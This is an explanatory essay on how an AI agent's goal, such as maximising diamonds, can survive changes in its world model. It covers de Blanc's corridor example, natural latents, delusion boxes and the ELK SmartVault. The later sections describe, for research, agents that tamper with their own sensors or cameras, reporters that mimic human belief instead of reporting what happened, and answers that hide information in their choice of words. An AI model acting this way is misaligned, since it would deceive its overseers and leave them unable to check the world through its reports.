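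The decision about carbon-14 hardly matters for diamonds, because carbon-14 is extremely rare in nature. Arbital compares it to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of a being whose interests matter a great deal. Someone who has met only humans and rocks can apply the word "person" without difficulty. If they redefine it in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, the new definition will include or exclude chimpanzees, whether or not anyone thought about them. Such decisions matter more when the agent is a maximiser, because if a borderline case takes fewer resources to produce than a typical one, the agent will produce mostly borderline cases.

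Arbital suggests separating the technical question from the moral one. Researchers could first ask how a goal should carry over from atoms to nuclei if carbon had only one kind of nucleus. This would make the problem easier to study, but an agent in the real world would still need an answer for carbon-14.

### New descriptions without new physics

A realistic agent would run into the problem when it made its model more efficient, which, according to Arbital, would probably happen long before it discovered any new physics. A one-carat diamond contains about 10²² atoms, far too many to list, so the agent might start by listing the atoms in a tiny crystal and later replace the list with a single entry for the material and weight. The rule that counts type-6 entries would then return 0, although the agent's beliefs about diamonds had not changed.

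Learned world models already change in this way. Under the assumptions of Klindt and colleagues' theorem, training recovers the true quantities only up to a rotation, so two equally good encoders can represent the same quantity with different combinations of output numbers. Singh's formula for reading the dot's position in TwoRoom would probably fail on another encoder until someone refitted it.

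A realistic agent would also use several levels of detail. It might think about wings when designing an aeroplane, atoms when doing chemistry, and nuclei when designing a reactor. This suggests attaching the goal to a higher level, where "diamond" is a hard, clear material, and leaving the lower levels free to change. *Embedded Agency* gives a reason for optimism: everything people value exists in high-level models, so their values can survive a revolution in physics, just as jewellers kept selling diamonds after physicists discovered the nucleus.

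But standard probability theory has no good account of such multi-level maps, including when an agent should switch from a rough model to a detailed one and how to translate between them. If the two models conflict, the cause may be a harmless approximation or a serious mistake in either one. *Embedded Agency* also leaves open what should happen to a goal when the high-level model changes. Soares, too, expects that ontology identification will require a better understanding of multi-level models. The theory of natural latents, an attempt to identify which high-level concepts different models will share, addresses part of this problem.

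### Three ways to point to diamond

Arbital's first proposal is to restrict the agent's hypotheses to a language that people can read but that can still describe almost any world. In a language of objects, categories and causes, the best model might already contain diamond as category 803,844. A program could look for that category by its structure, as in the search for carbon described above, and repeat the search whenever the model changed.

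A readable language doesn't guarantee a readable model. If the language fits the real world poorly, the best hypothesis may be a readable description of a computer that runs some other, unreadable program, as happened with AIXI-atomic. The search also works only if the programmers can guess roughly how an unfamiliar model would represent carbon.

Another proposal is to show the agent labelled pictures and define diamond as whatever causes the pictures of diamonds. This doesn't require anyone to know what diamonds are made of. But a picture has many causes, including the stone, the light that reaches the camera and the person who chose what to photograph, and the agent can't tell from the labels alone which one is meant.

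Arbital also describes a stranger risk, which it calls Christiano's hack. An agent advanced enough to reason about distant superintelligences might conclude that one of them is simulating many agents just like itself. The most probable cause of the agent's pictures would then be the simulator, which could make that cause anything it chose. This risk depends on several speculative assumptions, and a simple agent would not reason this way.

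The agent could also ask its programmers whenever the meaning of its goal became unclear. But it would have to find the programmers in its own model, where the same problem can come up again. If it defines programmers as consisting of carbon atoms, it may report that "all I can find in this universe are quantum fields." Defining them by what appears on a particular webcam avoids this, but then whatever controls the webcam counts as the programmers.

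The agent also needs to know which questions to ask. Soares imagines a system learning what people value. It spends a week asking about wind patterns and another about elevation differences, and by the time it asks whether brains matter, the programmers have lost interest.

Asking could still work if the model changed slowly. Arbital accepts that programmers might avoid the problem in practice if they could read each update in time, or if the agent kept certain levels of its model fixed. Soares suggests that the agent keep its labelled examples and, each time its model improves, work out again what the labels refer to. He finds this promising but thinks that stating it formally will require new ideas.

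### Several problems of unequal difficulty

These proposals treat ontology identification as one problem. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis, argues that the name covers several problems and that researchers should start with the easier ones. He distinguishes these kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Example | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
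| Simple reduction | Heat turns out to be the motion of molecules | A bridge law, which links a term in one theory to a term in the other |
| Multiple realisability | Different combinations of genes can give blue eyes | Evidence or theory that shows which low-level states belong together |
| Incommensurability | "Mass" means different things in Newton's and Einstein's physics | An understanding of both theories |
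| Environmental context | An agent that drives people to work learns how large the universe is | A way to tell whether the wider view matters to its goal |
| Social context | Societies change their view of who counts as a person | Evidence from how people speak and behave |

Pärnpuu considers incommensurability the hardest case, because neither logic nor more data can connect the old concepts to the new ones. In his scheme, going from carbon atoms to nuclei with six protons looks like a simple reduction. The carbon-14 question is closer to multiple realisability, since different nuclei produce the same chemistry. He expects the further step to quantum physics to require a broader grasp of the theory, so even the diamond example includes both easy and hard problems.

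The scheme is useful for choosing research problems, but an agent using it would first have to recognise which kind of change it faced. For changes of environmental context, Pärnpuu suggests that the agent compare its success rate under the old and new models and keep the model with the higher rate. He admits that if the change has damaged the measure of success, the measure may still return figures, but they would be distorted.

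Pärnpuu reproduces a list by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong that ranks the possible effects of such a crisis by danger. Armstrong considers the danger low if the goal becomes so scrambled that the agent can't influence it, and greatest if the change adds a lot of noise to the goal, because people would find that hard to detect.

### The case that a learned model will contain diamond

A critic who commented on Arbital's article thinks the whole problem comes from the choice of example. The critic argues that diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition into the agent by hand, which everyone agrees won't work for real goals. An agent that learned what "programmer" means from experience could relearn it the same way after a change in physics. The critic adds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to reach the same objection independently, but accepts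 that getting agents to care about things in the outside world is a real problem.

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* works out how learning might solve it. The essay describes an imagined training process, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong:

1. A large network learns to predict images and other data, including recordings of people who go towards diamonds because they want them. Predicting these people well should favour learning the concept that they use.
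2. The network controls a robot, and training rewards it for approaching diamonds.
3. The trainers replace the diamonds with other objects and penalise the robot for approaching those, so that it doesn't learn a rule such as "go to shiny things".
4. The tasks become harder, from walking across a room to mazes and chess, but each one ends at a diamond. Training therefore keeps strengthening the diamond concept while the agent becomes more capable.

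The agent would then aim for typical diamonds, and nobody would have to define the required purity or arrangement of atoms. It might never need to settle the carbon-14 question. Once it understood its own training, it would also have a reason to protect this motive, because losing it would lead to fewer diamonds.

Some recent evidence supports the first step. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared models of molecules, materials and proteins that differ in design, training task and type of input. Their internal representations were significantly similar, and models that performed better had more similar representations. If good models of matter tend to represent it in similar ways, a new model is more likely to contain something close to the old concept of diamond. But two representations can be similar overall and still differ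 on a particular concept. A usable goal also requires a way to find the concept in the new model and connect it to the agent's choices.

The essay also changes the task from maximising diamonds to making a lot of them, and says it is extremely hard to get an agent that settles on optimising a single quantity. This change is reasonable for building something useful, but it leaves Yudkowsky's original problem unsolved. It also matters for safety, because a concept that recognises ordinary diamonds may wrongly accept other things when an agent searches for whatever activates it most strongly. For example, the image classifier that labelled a mosaic of coloured blocks a cat could presumably recognise ordinary cats.

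Changes of ontology are still among the essay's open questions, and they should become more common as agents improve. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on the AXRP podcast, Armstrong suggests thinking of a gain in capability as a change of world model, and says that after an extreme change it may not be clear what to do. The essay's example is an agent that believes it is a robot and wants to be near diamonds. It then discovers that it is running on computers spread across a server farm, and has to work out what being near anything would mean.

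## The corridor example: translating a goal into a new world model

When an agent replaces its world model, its goal may refer to states that the new model does not contain. Peter de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* proposes a way to resolve it for very simple models. The agent looks for a map from the states of the new model to those of the old one, then scores each new state by the old states it corresponds to. The paper's example has nine states in all, so the result is easy to check.

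### From four cells to five

The agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move one cell left or right, and if it moves into an end wall, it stays where it is. Its sensor reads left end, right end or neither. The goal is to stand at the right end, so the utility function *U* is 1 for the fourth cell and 0 for the others. Then the agent learns that the corridor has five cells.

Most people would expect the agent to go to the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that it might stop one cell short, since the corridor is longer than in its old model. But *U* has only four entries, and the agent now has five states to score.

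The missing piece is a map φ, which takes a new cell and returns a probability for each old cell. The translated goal is *U*∘φ, which means "apply φ, then *U*":

> (*U*∘φ)(new cell *j*) = Σ *U*(old cell *i*) · φ(*i*, *j*)

where the sum runs over the old cells *i*. The map goes from new to old because the new states need scores and only the old states have them. De Blanc wants φ to depend on the structure of the two models and not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match their states one to one, and if they have nearly the same structure, it should come close to doing so.

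### Making each model simulate the other

Each model consists of probability tables. For each action *x*, a transition matrix *T*ˣ gives the probability of each next cell given the current cell. A sensor matrix *A* gives the probability of each reading in each cell. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

A good φ should let the agent use the old model to predict moves in the new corridor:

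1. φ translates the current new cell into old cells.
2. The old model predicts the result of the move.
3. A second map, φ⁻¹, translates the result back into new cells.

In matrix form, φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ should be close to *T*₁ˣ. The new model should also be able to simulate the old one in the same way, so φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to *T*₀ˣ. (Despite the notation, φ⁻¹ need not be an exact inverse.) The models should also match on sensor readings, so *A*₀φ should be close to *A*₁, and *A*₁φ⁻¹ close to *A*₀.

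De Blanc measures mismatch by Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution *P* and an approximation *Q*, it is

> *D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*k*) · log₂(*P*(*k*)/*Q*(*k*))

This is 0 if the two are the same. If *P* is certain of an outcome to which *Q* gives a probability of one half, the divergence is 1 bit. At one quarter it is 2 bits, and if *Q* rules the outcome out, it is infinite. For two matrices, the divergence is the sum over their columns. A search program then looks for the pair of maps that minimises the total:

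> Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ‖φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁‖*A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ‖φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀‖*A*₁φ⁻¹)

The printed formula has an extra factor in front of the sensor matrices. This must be a misprint, because with that factor the matrices have the wrong sizes to multiply, and the surrounding text describes the version above.

The best φ from ten runs of the program was:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
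|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Since *U* is 1 for old cell 4 and 0 elsewhere, *U*∘φ is the bottom row. The new right-hand cell gets a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would expect.

This result follows from the sensor readings, because new cell 5 always gives the reading "right end" and old cell 4 is the only old cell that does. Matching new cell 5 even partly with another old cell would increase the mismatch. The three middle cells in the new model all give the same reading, so only the moves can tell them apart. New cell 4 is one move from the right end, as old cell 3 was, but new cell 3 isn't next to either end, and no old cell is like that. If φ matched new cell 3 with old cell 3 alone, the old model would predict that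 a move to the right reaches the end, which never happens. Matching it with old cell 2 alone would cause the same error for a move to the left. An even split between the two gives some probability to what really happens in either direction.

The old model still simulates the middle of the corridor badly. A move to the right from new cell 2 leads to cell 3, but the route through the old model gives cell 3 a probability of only 0.283 and cell 4 a probability of 0.715. That prediction has a divergence of about 1.8 bits. De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends and roughly true of the old middle cells, which return to themselves with a probability of about 0.85. But new cell 3 returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours.

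### A goal in the middle of the corridor

Suppose the agent's goal were to stand in old cell 3 instead. Then *U*∘φ is the third row of the table, (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0). The agent goes to new cell 4 if it can, and values new cell 3 about half as much.

Whether the user wanted this depends on why they chose the third cell. Old cell 3 was two moves from the left end and one from the right, and no cell in the longer corridor is both. If the user chose it because there is a socket one step from the right-hand wall, new cell 4 is correct. If the socket is two steps from the left-hand wall, the agent should stop at new cell 3 but will walk past it. If the user wanted a place two thirds of the way along, new cell 4 is the closest, at three quarters. The old model doesn't contain the user's reason, so comparing the two models can't recover it.

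The utility of 0.496 is also odd. It looks like the agent's uncertainty about whether new cell 3 is "really" old cell 3, but no observation could settle that. It still affects the agent's decisions. If the agent can choose between a certain trip to new cell 3 and a gamble with a 60% chance of cell 4 and a 40% chance of cell 1, it takes the gamble, because 0.6 is more than 0.496. A user whose socket is in cell 3 would find this choice strange.

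De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and hopes that others will improve on it. The search program found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves even though a better map exists. An agent that settled on a different one could end up with a different goal, and the procedure has no way to detect this. The method also covers only models with a finite list of states, and the calculation becomes impractical when the list is long. Both models must use the same sensors and actions, and time steps of the same length. This is a serious restriction because the sensor determined that the goal was at the right end, and an agent that gets a better camera no longer has the same readings to compare.

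The method also returns a map even when the two models fit each other poorly. A large remaining mismatch could be a warning that the goal has not carried over, but de Blanc sets no threshold for it.

If the method worked at scale, a diamond maximiser would not become indifferent between outcomes when its model contains no atoms. De Blanc imagines a programmer who writes the utility function for one readable model, and a program that translates it to every other model before anyone switches the agent on, so that each model has its own scores.

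### When a translation must exist

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask what properties a variable must have for every other good model of the same data to contain it.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to everything they might observe in two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Their models may explain these observations by different latent variables. Two conditions matter:

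- **Mediation.** Once the latent variable is known, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂. In symbols, *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) · *P*(*X*₂ | Λ), where Λ is the latent variable.
- **Redundancy.** Anyone can work out the latent variable from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is approximately one. Measuring any sizeable portion of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and once you know the temperature, the motion of the molecules in one portion gives you almost no information about the motion in a distant one.

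The theorem applies when Alice's and Bob's latent variables both mediate between *X*₁ and *X*₂. Alice can then be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

In the exact case, mediation means that *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once the value of Bob's variable is fixed. Alice's variable can be calculated from either one, and the two calculations always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. So for each value of Bob's variable, Alice's has a single value, which means that Bob's determines hers.

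For the other direction, Bob can use *X*₁ itself as his latent variable, since *X*₂ adds no information about *X*₁ once he knows it. Alice's variable must then be a function of *X*₁. Bob could equally use *X*₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of each, as the redundancy condition requires.

For example, suppose a workshop paints each bicycle red or blue, and two cameras photograph the frame and the mudguard under lighting that varies independently. Alice explains the photographs by the bicycle's colour. Bob has no variable for colour and explains them by the tin the paint came from. Tins 1 and 2 hold the same red paint, and tins 3 and 4 hold the same blue paint. Both models predict the same photographs. Since either photograph reveals the colour, the tin must determine the colour, and it does. Alice's goal of a red bicycle therefore becomes a score of 1 for tins 1 and 2 and 0 for tins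 3 and 4. This is the same construction as *U*∘φ, except that every state in Bob's model has one definite counterpart in Alice's.

The translation fails in the other direction. If Bob wants paint from tin 1, nothing in Alice's model corresponds to that goal, because a photograph doesn't show whether the red came from tin 1 or tin 2.

Real variables rarely meet the conditions exactly, but the theorem still holds approximately when the errors are small. Wentworth and Lorell work through the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this with a second batch. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, unless the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for a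 fair coin toss. By the theorem, the coin's bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

The other model does not have to be readable. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice models a list of numbers as rolls of a loaded die, and Bob models the same list with a large neural network. If a researcher finds activity inside the network that mediates between the first 100 numbers and the next 100, that activity must approximately encode the die's bias, though it may encode other things too. This would help someone look for the variable a goal refers to in a learned world model. However, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, so someone still has to find it. De Blanc's method does produce a map, but it does not guarantee that the map is right.

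### When the new model predicts better

The corridor agent cannot rely on the theorem, because its two models make different predictions. Three moves from the left end take it to the right end in the old model, but leave it one cell short in the new one. An ontological crisis often begins with a failed prediction like this, so the theorem seems not to apply to the cases that matter most.

The exclusion is narrower than it looks, because the agents need to agree only about the parts of the world they are comparing, according to a reply to a reader under *Why Care About Natural Latents?* Suppose the corridor agent starts at one of the two ends, with equal probability, and pushes against the wall. Both models predict the same reading before and after the push. "Which end" is therefore a natural latent between the two readings, and the goal of standing at the right end carries over. The models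 don't agree in this way about old cell 3. An agent could identify that cell by counting two moves to the left end and one to the right, but the new model predicts that nobody will ever observe both.

However, two agents can nearly agree in their predictions and still have very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample with a channel that carries a message of a million random bits. The output equals the input if the channel works and is unrelated noise if it is broken. Alice is almost sure that it works and Bob is almost sure that it is broken, but each gives the other possibility a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, or one in 10¹⁵. Their predictions therefore differ by only about 50 bits of divergence, compared with the million bits in the message. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire message, because she expects it at both ends, while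 Bob's is empty, because he expects the two ends to share nothing. An agent that starts with Alice's beliefs and sees 50 bits of evidence for a fault could lose a million-bit variable from its model, along with any goal that refers to it.

Choosing a different natural latent partly solves the problem, because Alice and Bob then agree, to within about 100 bits, on what each value of the variable would imply about the message. A later addition to the essay proves a general bound of this kind, but the bound weakens as the number of observed variables grows.

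A reader replies that the counterexample may be harmless, since one short experiment can rightly overturn a whole theory of how the brain works. Another comment suggests that a realistic agent would keep the working channel and the broken one as separate hypotheses, each with its own variables. That seems right for prediction, but it solves only part of the problem for goals, because the agent still has to decide what a goal about the message is worth if the channel is broken.

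### Goals that are not natural latents

A goal about the position of a particular molecule fails the redundancy condition, because only the part of the gas that contains the molecule reveals where it is. A different model that predicts just as well may have no variable for that position. The theorem doesn't rule out a translation, since Bob may happen to track the same molecule, but Alice can't count on one.

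More ordinary goals can also fail to translate. A comment under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* describes a bathroom where the temperature determines whether the mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. Once you know the temperature, you learn nothing more about your skin from the mirror. Once you have seen the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin. But you can't work out the exact temperature from either. The variable that carries over is coarser, roughly whether it is cold enough for the mirror to fog. A goal of keeping the room above that point would carry over to a new world model, but a goal of keeping it at exactly 21 degrees might not.

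The post contains an attempted proof that such a coarser variable always exists when a variable like the temperature approximately meets the weaker conditions, but one step turned out to be invalid. A computer-checked proof followed in August 2026. Its first version allowed the total error to grow by a factor of up to 1,771, so 0.01 bits could become nearly 18 bits. Later versions cut the factor to 96, which is still too large for most practical purposes.

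Many pairs of observations have no useful natural latent. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* says that everyday concepts such as cars and trees probably consist of several natural latents combined in more complicated structures, and it presents the theorem as a foundation for describing those structures. The essay connects this to the pointers problem, because people's goals also refer to latent variables in their own models. Until someone works out those structures, the guarantee applies to quantities such as the bias of a die or the temperature of a gas, and we can only hope that it extends to most of what people want.

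### Whether learned concepts converge

A goal could still carry over in practice if different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect this where natural latents exist. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for everything two parts of the world share, so it is useful for a system with limited capacity to store. It is also the largest variable that can be worked out from either part alone, which makes it useful to track when inputs may be missing.

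They also cite evidence from neural networks. The Platonic representation hypothesis, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarises it, is that networks represent things more similarly as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. This would suggest that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

The main objection is that these networks may be alike only because they learn from the same material. People took the photographs and wrote the text, often about the same things. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes the similarity it finds among language models to shared data and shared design. It compares them by centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, with 1 for a perfect match. Trained models averaged 0.612, but untrained models with random weights reached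 0.864, so training had made the models less alike by this measure. This is good evidence that a high score alone doesn't show that two models have learned the same concepts. It is weaker evidence that they haven't, because a measure that gives random networks 0.864 may miss the similarities that come from learning.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested the objection by training pairs of small models and controlling how much training data each pair shared. More shared data generally went with more similar representations, as the objection predicts. They also made a set of images that each contain a coloured shape and a digit. Both models in a pair were trained on identical images, but one might learn to name the shape and the other the digit. The more their tasks overlapped, the more alike the models became.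 The effect was strongest when both data and tasks overlapped. Neither shared data nor a shared world can therefore be the whole explanation, since models trained on the same images still differed according to their tasks.

The evidence from large models is less clear. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) finds common structure between vision models and language models, and between vision models with very different training sets. It concludes that shared data are not the only cause of this structure, but acknowledges that nobody has fully separated the effects of shared data and a shared world.

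Researchers also disagree about how much structure the models share. One view is that larger models agree more about which inputs are close neighbours but not about the overall arrangement, because most of the apparent growth in overall agreement disappears after a statistical correction. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that the correction itself can make this growth disappear, so overall convergence remains an open question. This matters when a designer defines a goal by examples. If two models agree only about close neighbours, the goal should carry over for states that resemble the examples, but it may not for the very different states that a planner might search.

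Learning from the same data as humans may be enough to give an agent human concepts at the start. The agent may not keep those concepts if it goes on to learn from its own experiments, because its data will then differ from ours, and new data are a common cause of ontological crises.

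## The guarded diamond: a predicted future that only looks right on camera

If nobody can identify which part of an agent's world model represents the diamond, a designer can score the predicted camera images instead. But then a plan that interferes with the camera can score as well as a plan that protects the diamond, as with the agent that shows pictures of diamonds to its own webcam.

### Agents that can rewrite their inputs

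*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this shortcut with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program *d* for the box. When the world produces an observation *o*, the agent receives *d*(*o*). If *d* changes nothing, the agent sees the world as it is, but it can choose any other program.

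They consider four agents with unlimited computing power, modelled on AIXI. One receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can program the box to report the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let *r* be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least *p* per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most *p* · *r* + (1 − *p*), even if a world without a box always paid the full reward. The agent therefore uses the box once

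> *p* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

The threshold is two thirds when the average reward is 0.5. It rises to about 91% when the average reward is 0.9, and the agent can still reach that threshold by exploring.

Another agent, whose goal is defined by its observations, programs the box to show it the shortest sequence that counts as success. An agent that scores points for predicting its inputs uses the box to make them predictable. Only the agent that seeks inputs it can't yet predict has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but don't fully prove them. Better forecasts wouldn't change the results, since an agent that uses the box can predict its inputs perfectly.

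### Computing utility from the model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replies that an agent should first infer a model of the world from its observations and actions, then compute utility from the state of that model. He compares this to how he thinks about his dogs when they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness by that belief.

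In his main example, the world has three on-off variables that follow a nearly fixed pattern. The agent sees two of them and gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite both of its readings, which gives it a delusion box. If it leaves them alone, it can guess correctly every time, because the hidden variable always copies the previous value of one that the agent sees. If it overwrites them for one step, it has to rely on a rule that fails 1% of the time, so its next guess has a 99% chance of being right. The longer it keeps overwriting them, the closer that chance gets to 50%. The agent predicts this loss using its model, so it doesn't use the box.

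Hibbard shows this for two small examples but doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. The argument also depends on the world being slightly unpredictable. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would lose nothing by covering its sensors.

The larger gap is in matching the utility function to a variable in the agent's model. A designer writes the function before the agent has learned a model, so it can only describe the variable, and the agent must match that description to its model later. In the example, the description is "the variable that is not observed", and exactly one variable fits. For a goal such as keeping John Smith healthy, the learned model might contain nothing that fits, or several things. Hibbard assumes that some algorithm does the matching and expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write workable descriptions. This matching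 problem is another case of ontology identification. The model must also be accurate, as *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* illustrates with someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

### The SmartVault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider the case in which nobody can match descriptions to the model. They imagine the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. An AI operates it by the usual loop of predicting, scoring and choosing. Its world model, the predictor, forecasts the camera footage that would follow each sequence of actions, and its evaluator has learned to imitate people's judgements of footage. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow.

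Some action sequences stop the robber, while others let him take the diamond but leave a convincing fake or put a picture of the room in front of the lens. The predicted footage looks just as good for these plans, and the predictions are just as accurate, so they get the same score. Extra cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on having more sensors than the planner can get around.

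They look for the missing information inside the predictor. If a plan puts a screen in front of the lens, the predictor can forecast the footage correctly only if it has somehow accounted for the screen. So they add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in words, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The evaluator could then reject any plan for which the answer is no, however good the footage looks.

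### Two reporters that training cannot tell apart

To train the reporter, people need cases where they know the right answers. They can get these by letting a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious, and labeling the results. At least two kinds of reporter would learn to answer correctly in these cases.

The direct translator converts the predictor's state into human concepts. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. De Blanc's map between two corridors is a small example of such a translation. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

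| What happens | Can people label it? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Safe | Safe |
| A robber takes it in full view | Yes | Gone | Gone |
| A robber visibly puts up a screen, then takes it | Yes | Gone | Gone |
| The screen goes up between two camera frames | No | Gone | Safe |

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its errors on labelled cases. Both reporters already get these cases right, and adding more of the same kind wouldn't change that. Only the case in the last row would distinguish them, but people can't label it correctly because it looks to them like the first. If such a case did get into the training data, people would label it "safe", and training would favour the human simulator because it gives the same wrong answer.

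Someone could stage thefts and label them correctly because they know what they did. These labels would expose a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would still miss a trick based on physics nobody understands.

Christiano and colleagues don't claim that training would produce the human simulator. They reject a method if they can describe one plausible case where it fails, because they want methods that keep working as AI systems become much more capable, perhaps with little warning. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method can fail, but not how often it would fail.

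### Penalties meant to favour the translator

Neither reporter makes errors, so their answers don't distinguish them. Most proposals therefore also penalise something about how the reporter works, and training picks the one with the smaller penalty.

One proposal is to penalise complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, while the translator only needs to locate each human concept in the predictor. If the simulator takes 1,000 pages to describe and the translator takes 200, the penalty favours the translator. But the translator's length depends on the predictor. If the predictor models the world as quantum fields, the translator has to get from fields to atoms, molecules and finally objects, which might take 5,000 pages. The penalty would then favour the simulator, which still takes 1,000.

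Another proposal is to penalise the reporter for depending on the footage, which the predictor computes last. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber leaves with the diamond, while the simulator can answer only after the footage has been computed. Training could therefore penalise the reporter for all the computation that produced whatever it reads.

The counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once he has rigged the camera, a person is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is still undecided. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as either the diamond is sure to be safe or a person is sure to think so can stop reading earlier than the translator, so it gets a smaller penalty. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK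 prize results*, several entrants in the 197-entry contest proposed other ways to limit what the reporter reads. If the reporter can choose what to read as it goes, nearly the same counterexample applies.

Other entrants proposed rewarding varied answers. Two worlds can produce identical footage even if the diamond is safe in one and a hacked camera hides its theft in the other. The simulator has to give the same answer in both worlds, while the translator gives different answers. But a reporter can also vary its answers by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. If a person who saw the footage would think there was a 10% chance of theft, this reporter answers "gone" in a tenth of such cases, regardless of whether the diamond was stolen.

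A stronger version rewards answers that help another AI with some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's state. Random answers help little with this, but a reporter could still earn the reward by encoding information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that the worst case has a solution. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses diagrams of cause and effect to state the problem formally and derives impossibility results. It presents these results as a guide to the core difficulties and still expresses hope for practical proposals.

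### Many dictionaries fit the same answers

Even a reporter that only translated the predictor's state into answers could be wrong, because the labels don't determine how to translate it. Training in effect searches for a way of reading the state that matches all the labelled answers, and a large network allows many such readings.

Suppose the predictor has a million on-off units that behave like independent coin flips, and people label 20 yes-or-no cases. Each unit has a 1 in 2²⁰ (about one in a million) chance of matching all 20 labels, so on average about one unit will match by accident. The units also form about 500 billion pairs, and for roughly 480,000 of these, the rule "yes if exactly one of the two is on" will match every label.

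More labels soon eliminate accidents like these, but not a dictionary in which "the diamond is in the room" means "the camera shows a diamond", if the two statements agree in every case that people label. If the predictor has learned how people judge footage, the sentence could also mean "a person would say that the diamond is in the room". A perfectly literal translator that uses this last meaning gives the same answers as the human simulator.

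One possible remedy is to label parts of the predictor's network as well as answers. Researchers would work out what a group of units does, and the reporter would be trained on their explanations. Training would then favor a reporter that reflects how the predictor works, but the reporter would also learn any mistakes the researchers made.

### Experiments with tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into short Python programs. Each program puts a diamond in a list, then carries out actions by a protector and a robber. It then measures the greatest shine and the greatest hardness of anything in the vault, and checks whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". A robber might leave behind a rock as hard as a diamond, or someone might replace the function that prints the description.

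The training data included 5,000 programs with simple actions that never fool the measurements. Another 20,000 could also use actions that can fool them, and in a tenth of these programs all three measurements were positive although the diamond was gone. The researchers trained a small language model to predict the measurements, then tried to make it detect whether the diamond was really there, without labels showing which of the 20,000 programs still had it.

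One of the paper's methods uses the programs whose measurements disagree. If the hardness is right but the shine is wrong, something has probably interfered, so such cases can be used to train a probe (a simple classifier that reads a network's internal state) to recognize tampering. On the vault programs, four methods beat the simple baselines. The paper is inconsistent about how good they were. According to the text, none came close to a probe trained on the true answers, but according to the summary table, all four did.

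The same researchers also had GPT-4 write stories about an AI that has to earn a profit and may deceive its auditor. Learning from disagreements again worked best, but was far from perfect. On a dataset of faulty functions that pass their tests, the simple baselines did better than the new methods.

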